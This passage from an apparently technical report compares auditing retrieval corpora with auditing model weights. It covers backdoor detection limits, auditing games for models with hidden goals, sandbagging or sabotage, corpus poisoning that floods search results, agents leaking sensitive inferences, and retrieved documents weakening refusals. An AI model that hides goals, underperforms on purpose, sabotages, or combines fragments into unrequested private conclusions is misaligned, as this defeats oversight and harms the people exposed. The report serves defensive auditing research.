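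The white-box theorem doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and a different design. Khilar's survey lists later proofs for some image models and for a class of deep networks. The proof for deep networks holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. All of them assume an adversary who constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor that someone can install through poisoned training data. If that is right, the theorems apply more to a dishonest developer than to an outsider who slips documents into a training set. They still rule out a general test that would certify any model as clean.

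### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to text

The proofs depend on the fact that an auditor with all the weights can compute the output for any input, but can't find the harmful inputs by trial and error because they are too rare. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and someone with the key doesn't need to search them.

A false statement about a drug has no such gap because its content is in the words, which gives text an advantage over weights. Anyone who reads every chunk and recognises false statements will find all of them, and no cryptographic assumption can prevent this. The work of reading grows only in proportion to the size of the corpus.

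Being able to read a corpus doesn't make it safe, since nobody reads four billion chunks, and the readers in Qian's test could not reliably pick out fluent poisoned documents. Reading also reveals only what a text openly states. A writer can hide a coded message in an innocent-looking passage, and a reader without the code would miss it. The models that process the corpus also have weights. If the answering model has a backdoor, a harmless-looking phrase in a retrieved chunk could trigger it, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to the phrase.

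### Success rates that measure different things

It is tempting to put the results for corpora and weights side by side and see which is higher.

| Audit | What the auditor knew beforehand | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak web corpus | No list of defects | A native speaker's labels supported the reported problem | 6 of 7 findings |
| AuditBench | The model has a planted behaviour | One of ten guesses described it | 22.3–58.0% of runs |
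| Marks et al. game, AI agents | The model may have a hidden goal | The agent identified the goal | 13%, or 42% when pooled |
| HARP | The model hides a word | The guess was the word or close to it | 73% |
| ToxScreen | The feared behaviour and the trigger's position | The trigger came first in a list containing it | 14 of 28 |

The Slovak figure is a kind of precision. AuditBench measures recall for one planted problem per model and ignores wrong guesses, so an agent could score 100% on it with a precision of 10%. The Slovak agent's recall could be very low even though six of its findings were supported.

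The difficulty of finding hidden behaviour also depends on the test designer's choices. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The size of the problem has a similar effect on how hard a corpus is to audit. Researchers don't know where real cases fall on either scale of difficulty.

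Few of the tests on models include benign models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could find models that deliberately underperform, and the team preparing the models could include benign ones designed to attract false accusations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models in that game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign models. However, the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

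A fair comparison would plant the same problem, such as one false claim about a drug, in a corpus and in a model's weights, and give both auditors the same budget. It would include clean corpora and clean models to count false alarms. It would also have to account for what a successful audit produces. The Slovak agent's rules identify every matching document, while an agent that correctly guesses a model's secret loyalty can describe the behaviour but has no list of the questions that trigger it.

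## Predicting which documents will be retrieved together

A compositional hazard can do harm only if its documents reach the model together. For example, one chunk might list medical results for drug trial participants by number, while another matches the numbers to names. The auditor needs to know whether any question will bring both chunks into the model's input.

An auditor can't check every combination of documents. A corpus of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 5 × 10^17 for a billion documents. If a system returns ten documents per query, each query retrieves 45 pairs, so a hundred million queries retrieve at most 4.5 × 10^9 different pairs, or about nine of every billion possible pairs. For sets of three, the same queries retrieve at most about one in 10^16.

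Many combinations of documents probably never occur, because a retriever returns documents that resemble the question and therefore often resemble each other. An auditor who could prove that the retriever excludes most combinations would have much less to check.

### What the geometry of an index rules out

A typical retriever embeds each query and document as a vector of d numbers, scaled to length 1. It scores a document v against a query u with the inner product ⟨u, v⟩, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

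With d = 2, the vectors are points on a circle. Suppose six documents are evenly spaced around it. A query is another point on the circle and retrieves the k documents nearest to it. When k = 2, those documents are always neighbours, so no query can retrieve the other 9 of the 15 possible pairs.

More dimensions put more sets within reach. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a minimum number of dimensions for reaching all of them. They require every document in a set to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ is the margin. (Without a margin, a small rounding error could change which documents come back.) If every set of k documents has a query vector that returns it with margin γ, then

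C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents in a corpus of n. The proof is short:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with query vectors u_S and u_T. Pick a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T.
2. The query u_S scores i at least 2γ above j, and u_T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives ⟨u_S − u_T, v_i − v_j⟩ ≥ 4γ.
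3. The difference between two vectors of length 1 has length at most 2, and an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. So u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small balls fit. There is one ball for each set, which gives the bound.

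Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which they describe as roughly standard for current models. For a billion documents, the bound then gives:

| Documents in the set (k) | Dimensions needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 81 |
| 100 | 713 |
| 1,000 | 6,177 |

Web-scale search mostly uses embeddings with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. No system with embeddings of these sizes can return every set of 1,000 documents with this margin. But a RAG system usually returns about three to ten chunks, and for sets that small the minimum number of dimensions is far below what ordinary systems have. An auditor therefore can't use the bound to rule out any set of ten, although the bound doesn't prove that 81 dimensions are enough to return every such set.

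Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, that for sets of k documents in a large corpus, the guaranteed gap between scores can't exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions there are. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible for all sets once k exceeds about 25. The margin is therefore the obstacle for sets of 1,000, and adding dimensions wouldn't help.

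Wang and colleagues show that 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve any k documents from a corpus of any size, if the gap between their scores and the others' can be arbitrarily small. Each document gets its own number t and the vector (t, t², …, t^2k), so a query's score for the document is a polynomial in t. The query that retrieves the documents numbered t₁ to t_k has the polynomial −(t − t₁)² × … × (t − t_k)², without the constant term, which affects every score equally. This polynomial is highest at exactly those k numbers, so their documents rank first.

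Twenty dimensions are therefore enough, in theory, to retrieve any set of ten documents, but in practice the scores would be too close for a computer to distinguish. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues analysed a similar construction in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026). For a billion documents and sets of ten, their formula guarantees a margin of only about 10^−186. But they also proved that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margin grows only logarithmically with the size of the corpus.

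### A disputed limit on pairs

Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions an optimiser needs. They ignored text and adjusted the vectors directly, trying to give every pair of documents a query that returned both. They added documents until the optimiser failed. A hundred documents needed more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem requires only 4.

Extrapolating a curve fitted to these small experiments gives an estimate of the largest corpus in which every pair of documents can be returned on its own by some query. The estimate is about 4 million documents with 1,024 embedding dimensions and about 250 million with 4,096. On these figures, a corpus of a billion documents would contain pairs that no query can return on their own, even with 4,096 dimensions.

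The extrapolation seems to reflect the optimiser more than the geometry. Bangachev and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with two training losses, the formulas that an optimiser minimises. They got similar results with the loss that Weller and colleagues had used, but with the sigmoid loss, another common one, pairs needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the difficulty is in learning good vectors, not a lack of room for them. The 4 million and 250 million figures therefore don't give an auditor proof that a particular pair is safe.

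### Sets that exist in theory and sets that come back

Real retrievers return far fewer of the relevant documents than the document vectors in their indexes allow. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 20 datasets in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept each index fixed and searched directly for the query vector that would best return the documents marked as relevant to each query. On nearly every dataset, these vectors returned at least 95% of the relevant documents on average. The vectors that query encoders computed from the query's text rarely returned more than 50%, and often returned less than 25%.

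Training on the right answers helped only with the questions used for training. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions, one fine-tuned encoder found 98% of the relevant documents for its training questions but 24.5% for new ones. A retriever's results on the questions it was trained on can therefore be a very poor guide to what it will return for others.

A retriever that misses the intended pair of documents can still return a dangerous combination. It returns k documents whether or not they are the right ones, so when it misses the intended pair, it returns some other pair. Poor retrieval therefore makes it harder to predict which sets will appear, but it does not reduce the number of sets.

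The method does give an auditor a way to check one suspected set. The auditor looks for a query vector w with

⟨w, v_i⟩ > ⟨w, v_j⟩ for every document i in the set and every document j outside it.

Determining whether any query vector would make the index return exactly a given set of documents is a standard optimisation problem. Wikum and colleagues solved it for all the queries in a dataset within two to four hours, for corpora of up to about 500,000 documents. Even if such a vector exists, any sentence a user could type may not produce it, and nobody can list all the sentences to check.

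A proof that no such vector exists would be more useful but not enough for an auditor, because it would show only that the two documents can't be the top two. They could still both be in the top ten, so a system that returns ten documents could give the model both. In the circle example, a system that returns four documents instead of two can return opposite documents together.

The auditor also can't use the theorem to list which combinations of documents can't be retrieved together. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove in advance which types of combination will fail. The theorem covers retrievers that use one vector per text, but many systems add a keyword search or use several vectors per text.

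An AI agent that searches repeatedly can collect documents that no single query would retrieve together. It could fetch the trial results with one query and the list of names with another. If all vectors have length 1, a document gets the highest possible score when the query vector equals its own, so in principle every document in the index can be retrieved (though identical vectors would tie). An agent that makes ten searches and gets ten different documents from each can collect 100 documents, which form 4,950 pairs. Only 450 of those pairs are documents returned by the same search.

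### Why a share of the corpus is a poor measure of exposure

If an auditor can't prove that certain documents will never be retrieved together, the next best option is to measure which documents are retrieved. An experiment by Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shows that the percentage of the corpus a group of documents makes up reveals little about whether they will be retrieved. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, they placed a few poisoned documents aimed at one question in a small corpus and observed what happened to the search results for that question.

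They measured the quality of a ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In its simplest form, each relevant document in the top ten contributes 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is its rank, so a document contributes 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and about 0.29 in tenth. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If a question has one relevant document and five poisoned documents push it from first place to sixth, nDCG falls from 1 to 0.36.

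The table shows their results on SciFact, a set of 5,183 scientific abstracts with 300 test queries. The hybrid retriever combined a word-based ranking with a vector-based one.

| Poisoned documents | Share of the corpus | Average nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.465 |
| One, for the tested question | 0.02% | 0.328 |
| Five, for the tested question | 0.10% | 0.183 |
| Five for each of the 300 questions | 22.45% | 0.138 |

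Five poisoned documents caused most of the drop in nDCG. Adding another 1,495, aimed at the other questions, raised the poisoned share of the corpus more than 200-fold but lowered nDCG only from 0.183 to 0.138. An auditor could correctly report that 99.9% of the corpus was clean, and the operator would learn almost nothing about the tested question.

When the corpus held five poisoned documents, the retriever returned all five in its top ten, compared with about 0.01 on average if it had picked documents at random. In NFCorpus, a medical collection where five documents are 0.14% of the corpus, nDCG fell from 0.267 to 0.160. A small modern embedding model was no safer on SciFact, where its nDCG fell from 0.713 to about 0.27.

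Sung and colleagues point out that this is concentrated targeting, and that the same share of random errors would not have the same effect. They measured only the search results and did not generate answers. At least one relevant document remained in the hybrid retriever's top ten for 54.7% of the SciFact queries, down from 66.3%, so the model would often have received good and bad evidence together. The corpora were also tiny. In a billion documents, five would be 0.0000005%, and whether they still reached the top ten would depend on how well other pages matched the question.

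A second experiment measured how often poisoned passages make up most of what a model receives. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) took questions from Google users and added three poisoned passages per question to a pool of 50 candidates for the top five. At least one poisoned passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did, forming a majority, in 52.9%. The 94.1% figure may be too high for a real corpus, because the poisoned passages skipped the initial search that would normally select the pool.

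An auditor could look for such majorities by checking whether any passages in a retrieved set are unusually similar to each other and to the question. Li and colleagues tested this method with seven embedding models. It scored a poisoned set higher than an ordinary one 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But ordinary passages about the same event also resemble each other. The score could help an auditor decide which retrieved sets to read first, but it's too weak to determine which ones are poisoned.

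Retrieval can be concentrated without any attack. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) measured how unevenly four AI search services distributed their citations among websites in early 2026. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single site receives them all, averaged 0.715 and ranged from 0.671 for Perplexity to 0.782 for Google AI Mode. These figures exclude pages that a service retrieved but didn't cite. They still suggest that an auditor who starts with the most-used sources can cover a large share of what users receive.

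### Documents that almost never come back

Other documents hardly ever appear, even for questions they are relevant to. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *With Argus Eyes*, using Wikipedia. For an article on a church, for example, they took the subjects linked to it, such as Romanesque architecture, from Wikidata, a database of facts. They used the opening paragraph of each linked subject's article as a query. The retriever then ranked the church's paragraph against 799 others on subjects with no direct link to the query, and it succeeded if it placed the church's paragraph in the top 50.

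The article's Retrieval Probability Score is the share of linked subjects for which this works. For Contriever, a widely used retriever, the average was about 0.11. Picking 50 of the 800 at random would give 0.06, so Contriever did only slightly better than chance. Other retrievers did considerably better. The test is hard because a paragraph about Romanesque architecture is a much vaguer query than a question about the church, so the figure doesn't mean that Contriever misses 89% of answers to ordinary questions.

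The score can be predicted from a document's embedding alone. Taghavi and colleagues trained a simple model for each of eight retrievers, and the predictions correlated with the measured scores at between 0.64 and 0.78. Before the system receives any queries, an auditor can therefore flag documents that are unlikely to be retrieved.

An auditor can mostly leave these documents until last when the concern is harmful content, but one of them may correct other documents. If a clinic's corpus contains an old dosage table and a later notice withdrawing it, and the system retrieves only the table, the patient can get the wrong dose even though both documents were accurate as of their dates. The auditor should check whether the system retrieves such notices together with the documents they correct.

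### Replaying queries

The practical way to find out what a retriever returns is to send it a large collection of queries and record which documents come back. The language model doesn't have to generate any answers, so this takes much less compute than running the whole system.

The basic measure is retrievability. As *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) defines it, a document's retrievability is the number of queries in a given set for which it appears in the top c results. The ranking depends on the embedding model as well as the queries, so an auditor has to repeat the exercise when the operator changes models. An audit based on it could go as follows:

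1. Set up the search exactly as users get it, with the same query rewriting, filters and number of results. Operators of large systems often shorten or round their embeddings to save space, so a full-precision copy of the index may return different documents.
2. Collect real queries from the logs, keeping repeats, because a question that a thousand people ask matters more than one that a single person asks.
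3. Write synthetic queries for subjects where an error would be serious, with many wordings of each question. These cover questions that users haven't asked yet.
4. Run all the queries and record the documents returned, with their ranks. Recording the top 50 instead of the top ten also shows which documents would move up if others disappeared.
5. Count how often each document appears, and how often each pair appears together.
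6. Review the most frequent documents first, then every document returned for a high-stakes question, however rare it is.

Popular subjects can fill the whole review list. *T-Retrievability* (2025) sorts queries into topic groups (5,000 in its main experiment) and measures concentration within each group. An auditor can use the same grouping to take the most frequently retrieved documents from every topic, so that documents answering a few hundred questions about drug doses stay on the list even if a million questions are about opening hours.

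The last part of step 6 addresses poisoning. A document aimed at one question may be retrieved only for that question, which puts it near the bottom of a ranking by frequency. Covering such questions is manageable. With 500 high-stakes questions, 20 wordings of each and ten results per query, the auditor has at most 100,000 documents to review, and probably far fewer because different wordings of a question will mostly return the same documents. At a minute each, one person could review even 100,000 in less than a year.

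### What a replay can support, and what it misses

Replaying logged queries supports a claim about use, which an operator may care about more than a claim about the corpus. Suppose the auditor has reviewed every document that the replay returned, then draws 10,000 new queries at random from the same logs and finds that none returns an unreviewed document. By the same calculation as for random documents, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such queries would return an unreviewed document, regardless of the size of the corpus.

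Real results will seldom be that clean, and there is a quick way to estimate how far off they are. The expected number of new documents in the next query is roughly

(documents returned by exactly one query) / (number of queries replayed).

An auditor can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how many documents the next query will return that no earlier query did. Statisticians also use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a million queries have each returned ten documents, and two million documents were returned only once, the next query will return about two new documents. Reviewing every document seen so far would cover about eight of every ten results. The auditor can replay more queries until the estimate is low enough, or report the share of results the review would miss.

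Replay also reduces the list of pairs from one too long to work through to one that an auditor can sort. A million queries that return ten documents each produce at most 45 million pairs. The most frequent pairs are the obvious ones to test, by checking what a model does when it receives both documents.

All of these estimates assume that future queries resemble past ones. They don't cover someone deliberately looking for a question nobody else would ask, and news can change what people ask overnight. The synthetic queries help only with questions the auditor can imagine. With a hundred million queries, more than 99.9999% of possible pairs remain unobserved, and some of them are certainly reachable.

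Replaying a list of separate queries doesn't reproduce what an agent would collect, because an agent writes each query after reading the results of the last one. The auditor has to rerun whole tasks with the language model, which takes more compute, and treat everything the agent retrieved during a task as one set. Two runs of the same task may produce different sets, so the auditor has to run each task more than once.

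### Weights leave no list to replay

An auditor can run the same hundred million questions through a model without retrieval and record the answers, but there is no list of sources to record with them. A standard language model uses nearly all its weights to compute every token, so a log of the weights used would be almost the same for a question about Napoleon as for one about a drug. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and an operator can log which part, but that part doesn't correspond to a document or a fact.

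Combinations are much harder to examine in model weights than in a retrieval corpus. When a retriever returns ten documents, the auditor can identify each one and examine all 45 pairs. A model answering from its weights may combine information from any number of training documents, and the answer doesn't show which ones. If the model links a trial participant's number to a name, the auditor can see the link but can't count how often the model uses those two facts together, or review the most frequent combinations first.

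The limited-memory models described at the start of the report are a partial exception, since an operator can log their lookup calls.

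## Testing documents that are harmless one by one

An auditor can replay queries to list the sets of documents that reach the model together, but still has to find out which sets could do harm. Reading each document separately isn't enough, because several documents can together support a harmful conclusion that none of them contains.

### What makes a combination hazardous

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, define this hazard for AI agents that call tools, such as a calendar or a bank-statement reader. The definition works equally well for a retrieval corpus if retrieved chunks take the place of the tools' outputs. Let I be the user's request, O the collection of texts the agent receives, and S a conclusion that the task doesn't require. The hazard exists if:

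1. S is sensitive.
2. No single text o in O supports S, or (I, {o}) ⊬ S.
3. Some set M of two or more texts in O supports S, or (I, M) ⊢ S.

The symbol ⊢, which usually stands for logical proof, here means that a judge following fixed instructions considers S supported with high confidence. Qiao and colleagues are concerned with privacy, but S could just as well be a dangerous instruction or a false claim about a drug.

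In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report, and the assistant consults four sources:

| Source | What it contains | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | A restaurant charge | The user ate out |
| Calendar | A matching lunch | The user had an appointment |
| Contacts | Jason M., a recruiter at Competitor Corp. | The user knows a recruiter |
| Search history | "non-compete validity" | The user wondered about a contract term |

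A non-compete clause restricts an employee from joining a competitor. Taken together, the four records suggest that the user may be looking for a job with one. The assistant includes this conclusion in the report, which goes to the user's manager. The report didn't need it, and nobody had attacked the system or planted anything in it.

Sources differ in how strongly each one supports a conclusion on its own. The search alone makes it somewhat more likely that the user wants to leave, and a strict reviewer might flag it, but no reviewer would be alarmed by the restaurant charge.

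### Why reviewing each document cannot rule this out

Suppose a reviewer's verdict on a document depends only on that document. In the drug trial example, document A lists the results by participant number and document B matches the numbers to names. Assume that a corpus with only one of these documents is harmless, but a corpus with both reveals the patients' results.

The reviewer has to give each document the same verdict in every corpus. If A and B both pass, the hazard gets through. If either fails, the reviewer also removes it from a corpus where it was harmless. More time or skill wouldn't help, because the missing information is in the other document.

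A cautious operator could reject every document that might contribute to a hazard, but almost any document might. The U.S. government has faced this problem in protecting secrets. Under the mosaic theory, an adversary can assemble a secret from pieces that reveal little separately. Just Security quotes the legal scholar David Pozen, who explains that such pieces "can take on added significance where combined with other items of information". Officials have used the theory to withhold harmless-looking documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act.

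According to WNYC Studios, Pozen argued in a 2005 article that the mosaic theory is especially prone to abuse. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers it uncontroversial as a fact about the world but notes that people usually use it as an argument. Almost any document might complete some unspecified mosaic, and nobody can prove that it won't. An auditor who reports a compositional hazard should therefore name the conclusion and the documents that support it, so that others can check the claim.

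### What database designers learned

Database designers have worked on an easier version of the problem. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues describe two related difficulties in *NCSC Technical Report*, a guide from the U.S. National Computer Security Center. In the inference problem, people deduce restricted data from data they are allowed to see. In the aggregation problem, a collection needs more protection than any item in it.

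In a standard example, a company lets everyone see its employees' names and the salary figures it pays, but not who earns what. In a database, names and salaries have their own labelled columns, so a designer can restrict access to the table that links them. Ashby and colleagues think this kind of problem can be controlled through design, but they describe controlling large collections of similar records as an open research question.

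Ordinary documents have no such columns. A reader might be able to work out one person's salary from a budget that gives a department's total salaries and a newsletter that mentions the department has only one employee. The operator can't restrict access to the link between the person and the salary because no document states it.

The guide also lists eleven kinds of information that people use to make inferences. Seven come from the database, including the absence of a record and changes to records over time. The other four, such as specialist knowledge and common sense, come from outside. Many researchers simplify the problem by considering only the information in the database, but Ashby and colleagues warn that a real adversary will use outside information too. Even an auditor who tested every combination of documents in a corpus would miss a hazard if the corpus held the trial results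 and the reader already had the list of names.

### How often agents state the hidden conclusion

To test agents on such hazards, Qiao and colleagues built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 synthetic cases. They constructed each case backwards:

1. They chose a sensitive conclusion, such as a health condition, using privacy regulations as a guide.
2. They divided the evidence for it into two to five fragments, each meant to be insufficient alone.
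3. They put each fragment in a different tool's output, together with information needed for an ordinary task.
4. They added unrelated tools to bring the total to six.
5. They wrote a harmless request that requires every tool with a fragment but doesn't ask for the conclusion.

An agent saw the request and the tool descriptions and chose which tools to use. It then received those tools' stored outputs and wrote an answer. One language model judged whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the conclusion, and another reviewed those judgements. People who checked a 30% sample agreed with about 90% of the judge's labels.

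The six agents completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Leak rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received identical records for a background check. Both correctly reported that the records matched, but only Qwen3-32B added that a marker in the records referred to custody and a court outcome.

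| Fragments needed | Tasks completed | Conclusions leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

Leakage rose with the number of fragments in TOP-Bench, but the task there makes the agent collect every fragment. In a retrieval corpus, five particular documents are presumably much less likely to be retrieved together than two.

Instructions helped only a little when the models answered without reasoning first. Qiao and colleagues tried three, including one that restricted answers to what the task required, and average leakage across four models fell from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to complete tasks safely and to prefer safe answers over flawed ones. This lowered its leakage on 500 separate cases from 78.4% to 64.8%, compared with 74.0% for the best instruction.

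The gap between instructions and training looks smaller when the models can reason before answering. Reasoning alone lowered average leakage to 81.4%, and the best instruction lowered it another 11.6 percentage points, to 69.8%. Training without reasoning lowered leakage by 13.6 points, although the models and cases were not the same. All of these safeguards still left more than three in five cases leaking.

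Qiao and colleagues warn that TOP-Bench doesn't estimate how often such leaks happen in real use. Each case contains a hazard by design, whereas in a real system

P(leak) = P(the fragments reach the model together) × P(the model states the conclusion once it has them).

TOP-Bench estimates only the probability that a model states the conclusion once the fragments are together. If the fragments came together in one query out of 100,000, a leakage rate of 88.6% would produce about nine leaks per million queries. An auditor can use a replay to estimate how often a known set of fragments comes together, but can only guess how often unknown hazardous sets do.

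### Public pages about real people

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real web pages instead of synthetic records. They had an AI agent compile profiles of thirty consenting computer science researchers, starting from each person's name and affiliation.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running on GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
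| Agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The GPT-4o agent refused 30% of the requests. When it complied, it found more than four times as many facts as the experts in less than a third of the time. Chen and colleagues report a cost of under $3 per person.

The counts include both facts stated on a single page and conclusions drawn from several, so they don't isolate the effect of combining documents. Chen and colleagues chose researchers as subjects because so much reliable information about them is public, and describe the sample as a worst case. Most people would probably have shorter profiles.

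No single publisher could have prevented this by reviewing its own pages. A university that announces a prize has little reason to consider what a stranger could learn by combining the announcement with a conference programme and a social media post.

People also disagree about what counts as a violation. In a survey of 60 people by Chen and colleagues, participants rated conclusions assembled from several sources as more invasive than those inferred from one. But when asked whether investigating public information violates privacy at all, they gave answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion." An auditor therefore needs the operator to define which conclusions are sensitive before testing begins.

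The problem also affects accuracy. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) report in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* that a false claim spread over several plausible documents can influence a system's answers and is hard to detect by inspecting each document alone.

### Safe documents that weaken a model's refusals

Retrieved documents can also lead to a harmful answer that they don't support. Developers train models to refuse harmful questions, but An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that many models refuse these questions less often when the prompt contains retrieved text, even if the text is safe.

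Researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs retrieved from a Wikipedia corpus of about 20.5 million paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them.

To find out whether unsafe documents were responsible, An and colleagues had two language models judge each retrieved paragraph. They counted a retrieved set as unsafe if both judges flagged the same paragraph in it, which happened for 5.3% of the questions. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time with an unsafe set and 7.9% of the time with a safe one. Safe sets were so much more common that they still accounted for most of the unsafe answers:

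- safe sets: 94.7% × 7.9% ≈ 7.5% of all questions
- unsafe sets: 5.3% × 31.5% ≈ 1.7% of all questions

About 82% of the unsafe answers came when the model was given safe documents, so removing every flagged paragraph from the corpus would not have prevented most of them.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
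| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety barely changed when it was given safe documents. Gemma-7B seemed to become safer, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in Wikipedia. An and colleagues attribute its apparent safety to its difficulty using documents.

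An and colleagues noticed two patterns in the unsafe answers. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as using a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases, it added information from its weights that it would have withheld without the documents, even though it was told to use only the documents. They suspect that the model treats the request as harmless because summarising sources differs from the tasks used in safety training.

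The judges rated each paragraph separately, so a set that was harmful only in combination would have counted as safe. Some of the 82% could therefore be compositional hazards rather than weakened refusals, and the study doesn't separate the two.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) is a more controlled test of five small open models, most of them newer. It gave the models documents directly instead of relying on a retriever, and compared four conditions: no documents, a set containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

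All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer. Documents that were on topic but didn't contain it had much less effect. With these, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, and Phi was slightly less safe. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful. In one test, it refused a question about chemical weapons when it had no documents, but when given on-topic documents, it noted that they didn't contain the information and then answered anyway.

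Every model was safer with random documents than with none, so a longer prompt alone can't explain why models become less safe. Some of this added safety came from models replying that the documents didn't contain the requested information. A model that refuses for that reason may answer once someone adds a document that does.

The results are less alarming than those of An and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies define harmless documents differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out the document with the answer. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as safe if the judges didn't flag it, so it could still contain useful material, such as the text about GPS trackers. The studies also used different models and judges. The three automatic judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* agreed only moderately, with pairwise scores between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

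The effect therefore seems real but depends heavily on the model, and neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. The documents only expose a weakness in the model's weights, so an auditor won't find it by reading the corpus. The auditor has to ask the deployed model harmful questions while giving it the documents it would actually retrieve.

### Testing a suspected set

An auditor can look for both hazards by changing which documents the model receives. For a question that retrieved k documents, the auditor runs the system:

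1. with no documents,
2. with each document alone,
3. with all k documents together.

If a sensitive conclusion appears only when all the documents are present, the model has probably combined them. If it also appears with no documents, the model can reach it from its weights. If it appears with one document that doesn't support it, the model has probably supplied the rest. If the model refuses a request but gives an unsafe answer when the auditor adds harmless documents, that suggests weakened safety training.

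The auditor doesn't need to know the conclusion in advance, because comparing the answers can reveal it, but a person or another model still has to recognise it as sensitive. Answers also vary from run to run, so the auditor has to repeat each condition. With ten documents and ten repetitions, one question requires 120 runs, and a thousand high-stakes questions require 120,000. That is feasible for a list of important questions but not for every question users might ask.

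### Checking each set when the system uses it

A program could check each set of retrieved documents just before the model answers. Each query returns only one set, so this avoids testing every combination in advance. For ten chunks of 256 words, the program would read 2,560 words per query.

The program can usually judge ten chunks together rather than checking each of their 1,013 subsets of two or more. If two chunks support a conclusion, they normally still support it when the other eight are present, unless one of those contradicts them. The program can also consider the user's question and who will receive the answer, which nobody knows when reviewing a document for the index.

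Checking the documents retrieved for each query as a set would catch harmful combinations, including ones no auditor had thought to test. It would also cover documents added that morning.

Checking each retrieved set separately would miss combinations that someone collects over several queries, since each set could pass. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal studied a similar problem in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), using several AI agents that each held one harmless table. In one scenario, an adversary combines customer names, purchases and insurance claims to learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

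Patil and colleagues tested 119 scenarios with both sensitive and harmless combinations. In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the adversary failed, and the number after it is the percentage of harmless requests that succeeded.

| What the defending agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own table | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
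| Also a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
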